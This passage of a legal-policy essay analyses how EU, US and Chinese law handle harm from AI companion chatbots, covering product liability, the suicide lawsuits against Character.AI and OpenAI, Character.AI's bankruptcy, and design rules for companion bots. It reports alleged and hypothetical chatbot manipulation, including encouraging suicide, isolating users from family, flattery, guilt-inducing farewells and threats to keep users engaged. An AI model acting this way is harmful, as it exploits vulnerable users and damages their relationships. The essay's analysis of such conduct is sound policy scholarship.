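| It covered only subliminal techniques and a few vulnerabilities | Largely met. The bans now include manipulative and deceptive techniques, and social or economic situations |
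| It covered harm to individuals but not groups | Met in point (a). In point (b), only the recital mentions groups |
| It missed harm that accumulates | Partly met. Recital 29 includes it, but the article itself does not mention it |
| Companies could sell general-purpose systems and let customers do the manipulating | Partly met. The Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse |
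| It excluded distortion that arises from how a system's users behave | Mostly not met. The recital still excludes outside factors that a company could not reasonably foresee |
| It depended on harm at all | Not met. The harm must now also be "significant" |

The last change narrowed the bans in one way, while the others widened them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes the European Parliament's version of June 2023, which contains both kinds of change. The Future of Privacy Forum traces the wider list of techniques to Parliament's amendments. Dropping "physical or psychological" also allowed financial harm to count. But someone with real but moderate psychological harm would have had a better argument under the draft than under the Act.

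Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that legislators had alternatives to a harm test. Canada's federal privacy law allows organisations to use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The EU has since added a different alternative to Article 5, a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and nobody has to prove significant harm. Consent is a workable test for an image because it is clear what the person is agreeing to. It would be harder to apply to a relationship that changes over eight months, when even the user may not know what he has agreed to.

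Another route is EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices and, as the Commission notes, does not require the harm to be significant. Because it deals with decisions about buying and using products, it might cover a chatbot that frightens someone into renewing a subscription, but it would be harder to apply to one that slowly turned a user against his family.

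### Duty, causation and recognised injury

Anyone who wants compensation normally has to sue. In a negligence claim, the claimant must generally show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused an injury of a kind the courts recognise. Claims over lost friendships can fail on any of these points, but a recognised injury is usually the hardest to prove.

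A company normally has a duty to protect its customers from foreseeable physical injuries. Its duties are less clear when the injury is purely emotional or the victim is not a customer. In a pending case of the second kind, a woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A company would have much less trouble disputing a duty to preserve a user's friendship with his brother than a duty to people in danger of being shot.

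To establish causation, a claimant must usually show that the injury would not have happened without the company's carelessness. This test has the same difficulties as the counterfactual account of harm, since the company can say that the user would have become isolated anyway or used a rival's app. The claimant must also show that the carelessness and the injury are connected closely enough for the company to be responsible. Courts have often treated a suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, although there are exceptions.

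Courts limit claims for purely emotional injury because judges worry that distress is easy to feign and hard to value, and that almost any unpleasant event could otherwise lead to a lawsuit. In English law, a person who has suffered no physical injury can generally recover damages for negligently caused mental harm only if it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness, which excludes ordinary grief and distress. American rules vary between states, but many courts allow such claims only from people who were physically hurt or in danger, or who saw a close relative being injured.

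Lost relationships receive even less protection. Some American courts compensate a husband or wife for the loss of a partner's companionship, and some also compensate parents and children, but usually only when the defendant physically injured or killed the other person. Siblings and friends can rarely claim compensation. A few states, such as North Carolina, still allow people to sue a third party for destroying the affection in their marriage. Most states have abolished that claim, partly because they don't think courts should decide who is to blame when someone stops loving their spouse.

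Under these rules, the loss of a relationship cannot support a claim on its own. But once a claimant has proved a recognised injury, the court can often consider the injury's effect on ordinary life, including relationships, when it sets the award. If a chatbot's bad advice led to a breakdown that ended a man's friendships, the lost friendships could increase his award.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

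The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some of these claims easier. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and expressly treats software as a product. A claimant does not have to prove that the company was careless, only that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage.

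Personal injury under the directive includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A chatbot user who develops a depressive illness therefore no longer needs a physical injury as well to claim. But the directive's explanatory text refers to damage that affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment, so distress without a medically recognised condition does not qualify.

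The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. The company can rebut this presumption. A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Claimants might argue that Article 5 is such a rule. If courts agreed, a regulator's finding of illegal manipulation could help claimants win compensation.

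The directive does not treat information as a product, so a company might argue in court that a harmful reply was information and not a defect in its software. A claimant could answer that the complaint is about the chatbot's design, such as one that rewards flattery or keeps raising the subject of suicide. Companies update chatbots continually, so in the early cases the parties may disagree about whether the relevant version was released before or after the deadline.

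If the man later developed clinical depression and his doctor connected it with his isolation, he would have an injury that the directive covers. He would still have to persuade a court that the chatbot was defective and that it probably caused the illness, though the presumptions could help him if the evidence was too complex. If his brother became clinically depressed, the brother could in principle claim too, because the directive protects anyone injured by a defective product, whether or not they used it. But the brother would have to show that a defect in someone else's chatbot had made him ill by breaking up a relationship, and there may be many other reasons the two stopped speaking.

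### The lawsuits over deaths

The best-known claims against chatbot companies concern deaths, where serious injury is indisputable. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, alleging that the app was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She accepted that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She was also not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She was deciding only which claims could proceed, and did not rule on whether the app had caused the boy's death.

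No jury decided that either. Character.AI agreed early in 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. After the first lawsuits, the company had added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources and barred under-18s from open-ended chat. Legal pressure may therefore have changed the product without a verdict. But a settlement gives later claimants no ruling on causation or on whether dependence on a chatbot is an injury in itself.

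*Raine v. OpenAI* is a similar case about a general-purpose chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its response that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and blamed his misuse of the product. Here too, the dispute is about causation and responsibility, since the injury is not in doubt.

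More families have sued since. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, and Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes her claim as part of mounting litigation. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. The states' complaints share large identical passages, and many of their accusations resemble those Meta had recently settled over social media.

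In all the death cases, damage to relationships is part of the account of what happened, but the main injury is the death. The Raines allege that ChatGPT kept their son from confiding in them, which helps to explain how it might have contributed to his death. If he had lived but drifted away from his parents, the same conversations would probably not have supported a claim.

Cases in which the user survived test more directly whether a chatbot company can be liable for psychological injury. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a claim by a Californian with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more negligence claims against OpenAI in October, over the death of a 15-year-old and harms to mental health. Even if survivors'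 claims like these succeed, they would not establish that someone can be compensated for a lost friendship, as the Californian's claim involves a diagnosed disorder and self-harm.

### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

Even a claimant with a strong case can collect damages only if the defendant can pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* says the company blamed high development costs. The lawsuits were probably one of several causes.

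The filing was under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. The filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. People with unresolved claims have to submit them in the bankruptcy by a deadline, and they usually rank as unsecured creditors, behind lenders who hold collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. The same would apply to any unpaid part of the company's earlier settlements, unless insurance or a co-defendant covers it.

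Unsecured creditors may recover only part of what they are owed. The company reported debts of more than $50 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the platform in an auction on 1 December with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, so the two bids bring in at most $44.7 million in cash. But the company said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed, and at that rate it would lose another $21 million to $24 million before the sales close at the end of December. Its actual losses may be lower, since Disney has been providing services in the meantime.

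The sale may also protect the buyer from old claims. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces a court-approved notice of its plan to sell the assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. Claims then normally attach to the money from the sale rather than to the product. A family whose child was hurt in 2025 would have to seek payment from what remains of the old company, even though the app continues under a new owner. The new owner could still be liable for any harm it causes, and the bankruptcy does not automatically protect other defendants, such as Google.

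This arrangement especially disadvantages people whose harms develop slowly or go unrecognised. Someone who only realises in 2028 that a chatbot contributed to their depressive illness may find that the deadline has passed and the money has gone. There may be exceptions for people who had no proper notice. In 2016 a federal appeals court allowed some owners of cars with faulty ignition switches to sue the new General Motors, despite a similar sale order, because the old company had not told them about the defect. But those owners could point to a specific fault that the company had known about, whereas a former chatbot user would have to identify the fault as well as the injury.

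Claimants also need the chat logs, which may be the best evidence of what happened. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to an unrestricted transfer of users' conversations. The company replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, but that the buyer will not receive data from under-18s' accounts. This protects children's privacy, but somebody still has to preserve the records that injured children and their families may need in court. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December 2026.

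## Laws that restrict chatbot design without a harm test

A family that sues over a chatbot has to show an injury and trace it to the product. Legislators can avoid that difficulty by setting rules for how companies build chatbots. They still need a reason to think a design is dangerous, but nobody has to prove that it harmed a particular user. Speed limits work the same way, since a driver who exceeds one breaks the law even on an empty road. Several American states and China now have rules like this for companion chatbots, and the EU has a narrower one about disclosure.

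### The American state laws

New York was the first state to regulate companion chatbots, with a law that took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with such laws as of September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. California and New York have since each enacted a second, stricter law to protect children.

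| Law | Chatbots covered | Main duties | Age limits | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (January 2026) | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled; keep a suicide protocol; remind minors every three hours to take a break | Extra duties if the operator knows the user is under 18 | Suits by people who suffer "injury in fact" |
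| California, Adam's Law (mostly July 2027) | Same as SB 243 | Risk assessments, audits, parental controls, time limits, and reasonable measures against listed behaviours | Under 18; operators must determine users' ages or protect everyone | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer "actual harm" |
| New York, companion law (November 2025) | Those that remember users, ask unprompted about emotions and sustain personal dialogue | Keep a suicide protocol; remind users that the chatbot is not human | None | Attorney general |
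| New York, S9051B (January 2027) | Most generative AI that converses | Twelve prohibited "unsafe" features | Under 18; operators must check ages before offering these features | Attorney general |
| Common features of the twelve laws | Usually humanlike chatbots that sustain relationships; broader in five states | Disclosure and a crisis protocol in all twelve | Extra protection for minors in ten | Varies |

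These laws can cover products not sold as companions. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to include some general-purpose assistants. S9051B is broader, covering any generative AI system that has a natural language interface and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", with exceptions for tools such as customer service bots that cannot discuss other topics.

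Adam's Law also limits how much children can use a chatbot. The default limits are one hour per session and two hours a day. The chatbot can't send push notifications or use earlier conversations in later ones, with some exceptions, and only a parent can change these settings.

California may have left a six-month gap between its two chatbot laws. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but its own safeguards for children don't start until 1 July 2027. Under the wording reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), neither law would require break reminders for children during that gap.

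### Simulated emotion, flattery and discouraging users from leaving

The two newer laws list specific behaviours. The New York wording comes from the State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026).

| Behaviour | Adam's Law | S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated emotion | "Claiming that the companion chatbot is sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human" | Outputs suggesting it is a character that is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions" |
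| Flattery | "Using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" | "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" |
| Discouraging exit | "Discouraging the child from taking breaks or suggesting the child needs to return frequently" | No express clause; the closest bans "emotional appeals" |

New York's and California's laws would both cover a chatbot that answers a child's goodbye with "I need you!" New York's might not cover the most effective farewell message in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a hint that the chatbot still has something to say, because such a hint need not claim an emotion or appeal to one. California's clause fits it better, since the hint discourages the child from stopping. Washington and Oregon have a more specific rule for minors against messages in which the chatbot acts as though the user is abandoning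 it, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

New York's rule on isolation is clearer than California's. It prohibits outputs that encourage a child to "self-isolate", keep the conversations secret, or avoid seeking help. California's Adam's Law lists discouraging a child from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult, encouraging emotional reliance, and claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship. That list is narrower than the California State Senate's summary, which says the law covers manipulative outputs that promote isolation from friends and family. A chatbot that told a girl her friends were boring might break New York's rule but not California's.

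None of this would help the man who stopped seeing his brother, because he is an adult. In California, he would get a disclosure that the chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. In New York, he would get periodic reminders that it isn't human, but he presumably knows that already.

### Whether private suits bring the harm test back

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) gives SB 243 only one enforcement clause of its own, which lets a person who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation sue for an injunction and damages. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) lists this right to sue as one of the bill's two key issues. The duties apply whether or not anyone is hurt, but a person who sues under this clause must show an injury.

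The statute doesn't define "injury in fact". Courts elsewhere use the phrase for a concrete injury, actual or imminent, to the person suing. A teenager who didn't get a break reminder and went to bed would probably have no case. A teenager who became seriously distressed after months of late nights might have one, and it could be easier to make than a negligence claim because the clause doesn't require a psychiatric diagnosis. The teenager would still have to show that the missing reminders led to the distress.

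Once he had shown that, he would not have to put a dollar amount on it, because the clause awards actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a court counted each of 200 missed reminders as a separate violation, he could recover $200,000. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the right to sue drew attention because such claims could be large.

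Adam's Law has a stricter test for private suits. A child must suffer "actual harm", which must exceed $1,000 if it is financial and amount to "serious emotional distress" if it is emotional. A child who has gradually lost her friends but feels fine would have no claim for emotional harm, much as under the negligence rules. Public prosecutors don't need to show any such injury, and can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

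New York leaves enforcement of both its laws to the attorney general. Under S9051B, she doesn't have to show harm, so she can act before anyone is hurt. She can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. However, a family can't enforce the law itself, even if her office is too busy with other cases to act.

### China's rules for users of all ages

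China has gone further than any American state in restricting what chatbots may do with adults. On 27 December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)*, covering services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with people. Singer and Sheehan warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (2026) that the draft could place heavy new burdens on companies that make AI companions and chatbots.

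Regulators adopted a narrower text on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. It applies only where the emotional interaction is continuing, and it excludes services such as customer support, work assistants and educational tools that involve none. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out its duties article by article. For users of any age, a provider must:

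- not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence
- remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use
- show a prominent notice that the chatbot is AI if a user seems to be becoming dependent
- stop promptly when a user asks to leave, without prolonging the conversation
- give notice before closing the service, or publish one promptly if that is impossible

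Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives at all, and those under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services.

These rules mostly need no proof of harm, but one prohibition in Article 8 explicitly mentions damage to relationships. City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), describes it as covering excessive catering to users that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Latham & Watkins also use "and", so a regulator might have to show both dependence and a damaged relationship. Just Security reads the damage as an alternative to dependence. On either reading, the man's lost brother would matter to a Chinese regulator in a way that he does not under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act.

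The rule about a service's goals is weak for a different reason. A company can deny having the goal, and a regulator would then need internal documents or have to infer the goal from decisions such as rewarding staff for longer conversations. The fines are also small. They run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious cases or a refusal to correct a violation, and reach 200,000 yuan only if the violation endangers life or health and has harmful consequences. The power to suspend a service is a much greater threat to companies than the fines.

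ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, China's two biggest AI apps, shut down user-made personas around the July deadline, and Tencent's Yuanbao had done so on 30 June. Just Security describes some users mourning personas modelled on dead relatives, and others angry that a partner of two years would disappear with ten days' notice. Some parents were relieved. Smaller apps kept offering personas, so users could move to them.

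These closures show a drawback of regulating without a harm test. The companies removed companions without checking which users were worse off for having one, and contented users lost theirs too. Do and colleagues found that online communities became distressed after similar closures, so the rule may have caused some of the emotional harm it aims to prevent. The rule didn't require the companies to remove every custom persona, but it is unclear what counts as continuing emotional interaction, and removing them all was the safest way to comply.

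### Disclosure and the Digital Fairness Act in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The duty protects both adults and children and does not depend on harm. It doesn't require reminders, so a company that told a user once, eight months ago, has probably complied.

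The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law for online products. Its 2025 consultation covered dark patterns (interfaces that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make), addictive design and unfair personalisation. Rules on these practices could restrict manipulative farewells without requiring proof that they cause significant harm. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before it can become law and place any duties on chatbot companies.

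### Whether disclosures and reminders work

Disclosure can correct the mistaken belief that a chatbot is a person, which is worthwhile, especially for someone who is falling in love with it. But there is little reason to expect disclosure to weaken other kinds of influence, since in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, replies swayed people just as much when they attributed them to an AI as when they attributed them to a person. A reminder could even make an isolated person feel lonelier, though this is not an established finding.

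Researchers have published little on whether break reminders help chatbot users, so the closest evidence comes from other products. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied a pop-up message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot machine games on one gambling website. The message made players about nine times as likely to stop at that point, but only about 1% did.

Stricter limits may not work much better if people can get round them. From 2019, China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed about seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had fallen. They couldn't separate children from adults, so they may have missed a fall among children. Just Security reports that Chinese minors can evade age controls on companion apps by registering with an adult's identity or phone number.

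Break reminders also respond to long sessions, whereas cumulative harm can come from many short ones. If the man talked to his chatbot for two and a half hours every night, he would get a reminder each night in China but never in California, even if he were a child, because California's rule only applies at three hours. Someone who chats for an hour at breakfast and another at bedtime would get no reminder in either place. California's new daily limit for children avoids this problem.

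Rules about leaving have better evidence behind them. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells delay people, so a company that complied with such a rule would probably let users go sooner. The experiment on advance warning that Do and colleagues cite also gives some support to rules about notice. Neither finding shows that such rules would protect anyone's friendships.

### Objections to the design rules

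Critics say the new laws are too vague for companies to follow. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) calls the definitions in New York's bill subjective and predicts that companies will withdraw useful AI from young people. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa (2026) reports the forum's example in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*: when a child confides something and the chatbot replies that it is proud of her for doing so, a company cannot easily tell whether the reply is legitimate support or illegal flattery.

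The objection has merit because researchers also struggle to classify such replies. The detectors that Akpinar and colleagues tested were weakest at recognising claims of emotion, which New York prohibits. No company can guarantee that its chatbot will never make such a claim, but S9051B applies to features that produce a prohibited output "at any point" in an interaction.

Suppose 100,000 teenagers in New York each receive 20 chatbot replies a day, and one reply in 10,000 breaks a rule. That makes 200 bad replies a day. If each counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $5 million a day. A court might read the law less harshly, since it prohibits "design features" and a single reply is arguably not a feature. The attorney general can also clarify the rules through regulations. California addresses the problem more directly by requiring only "reasonable measures" to prevent the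 listed behaviours, so a company that tests its chatbot properly has a defence when the chatbot occasionally fails.

A separate complaint is that age checks may force an adult with an AI partner to prove his age to a company that holds his most intimate conversations. Under S9051B, a company may not give anyone the prohibited features until it has established that the user is not a minor, and it can't rely on the user's word. The law limits the risk by requiring companies to delete the information after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. Companies must also offer a method that either needs no government identification or lets users stay anonymous to them. In California, the app will usually receive only an age bracket from the phone's operating system.

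CCIA would reduce the burden by protecting only children under 13. That limit would have excluded the best-known cases, because Sewell Setzer was 14 and Adam Raine was 16.

Free speech is a harder issue in the United States, where courts are sceptical of laws that single out speech for its content. A ban on flattery does this more obviously than a limit on push notifications. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, a group whose members include Google and Meta, thinks S9051B's vague language raises First Amendment concerns. The state could answer that it is regulating the design of a product for children, and the judge in *Garcia* declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Time limits and memory settings would be easier to defend than rules about compliments, so a court might uphold some parts of these laws and strike down others.

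Restrictions can also take away something useful. *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that states are acting before they understand the benefits of companions, such as patient tutoring and a safe place to explore one's personality. California's governor made a similar point in 2025 when he vetoed a bill that would have kept children away from many companion chatbots, saying in his message, in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, that he did not want to "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of New York's bill covered reading and language-learning tools that pose none of the dangers of companions.

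New York's rule on memory illustrates the trade-off. It bars a chatbot from using personal or health information that a child revealed more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. This should make it harder for a chatbot to seem like an old friend, and Namvarpour and colleagues identified shared memory as one source of attachment. But suppose a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks on Tuesday about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the law may forbid the chatbot to use the earlier information to warn her. California avoids this result because its restriction on memory exempts information needed to keep a child safe. The objection is therefore a stronger argument for better drafting than for having no rule.

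Supporters accept losing some useful features to protect minors. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) argues that chatbots should not simulate companionship with children at all. That position is easier to defend for a 10-year-old with friends at school than for a lonely 17-year-old, but the law treats both the same.

### Impact assessments and lessons from family law

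Any list of prohibited behaviours will miss some harmful ones. Sylvia Lu's *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (2024) proposes impact assessments that require a company to work out how its system could hurt people, not just confirm that it has followed a procedure. This would bring harm back into the law, but the company would have to investigate before anyone complains, and nobody would have to prove an injury to a particular user.

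Adam's Law requires a company to assess the risk of certain harms to children, and take reasonable steps against them, before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. But psychological harm counts only if it would be "severe" for a reasonable child, and the law's list of harms doesn't include relational harm. An assessment before release also can't measure what happens over eight months of use. To learn that, the company would have to follow users after release, for example by switching off the chatbot's memory for a random half of adult volunteers and asking both groups about their friendships.

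The first independent audits of chatbots already on the market are due by 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which would almost certainly cover a company the size of Character.AI. China requires a safety assessment before launch, but Just Security notes that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence.

The American legal scholar Clare Huntington draws lessons from family law for AI companions. Family law is a useful comparison because it governs close relationships without treating them as suspect. It sets a minimum age for marriage and intervenes in abuse, but otherwise lets adults choose partners their relatives may dislike. A similar approach to chatbots would support firm limits for children and rules against coercive or controlling behaviour towards anyone, but not general efforts to stop adults from becoming attached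 to them. For example, it would protect a woman whose AI companion threatens suicide when she tries to leave it, but would not interfere with a widower who enjoys chatting with one in the evening.

Family law also regulates how relationships end. In much of the world, a court can grant a divorce without deciding that either spouse harmed the other, and it can still divide the property and arrange support. Similarly, a company that closes a companion service could owe its users things like reasonable notice and a copy of their conversations, even if closing it is the right decision. China's rules already provide for both, though they don't specify how much notice is enough. The comparison is limited because a divorce court balances the interests of two people who have each made a commitment, while a chatbot user's dispute is with a company, which may want to end the relationship because it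 is losing money.
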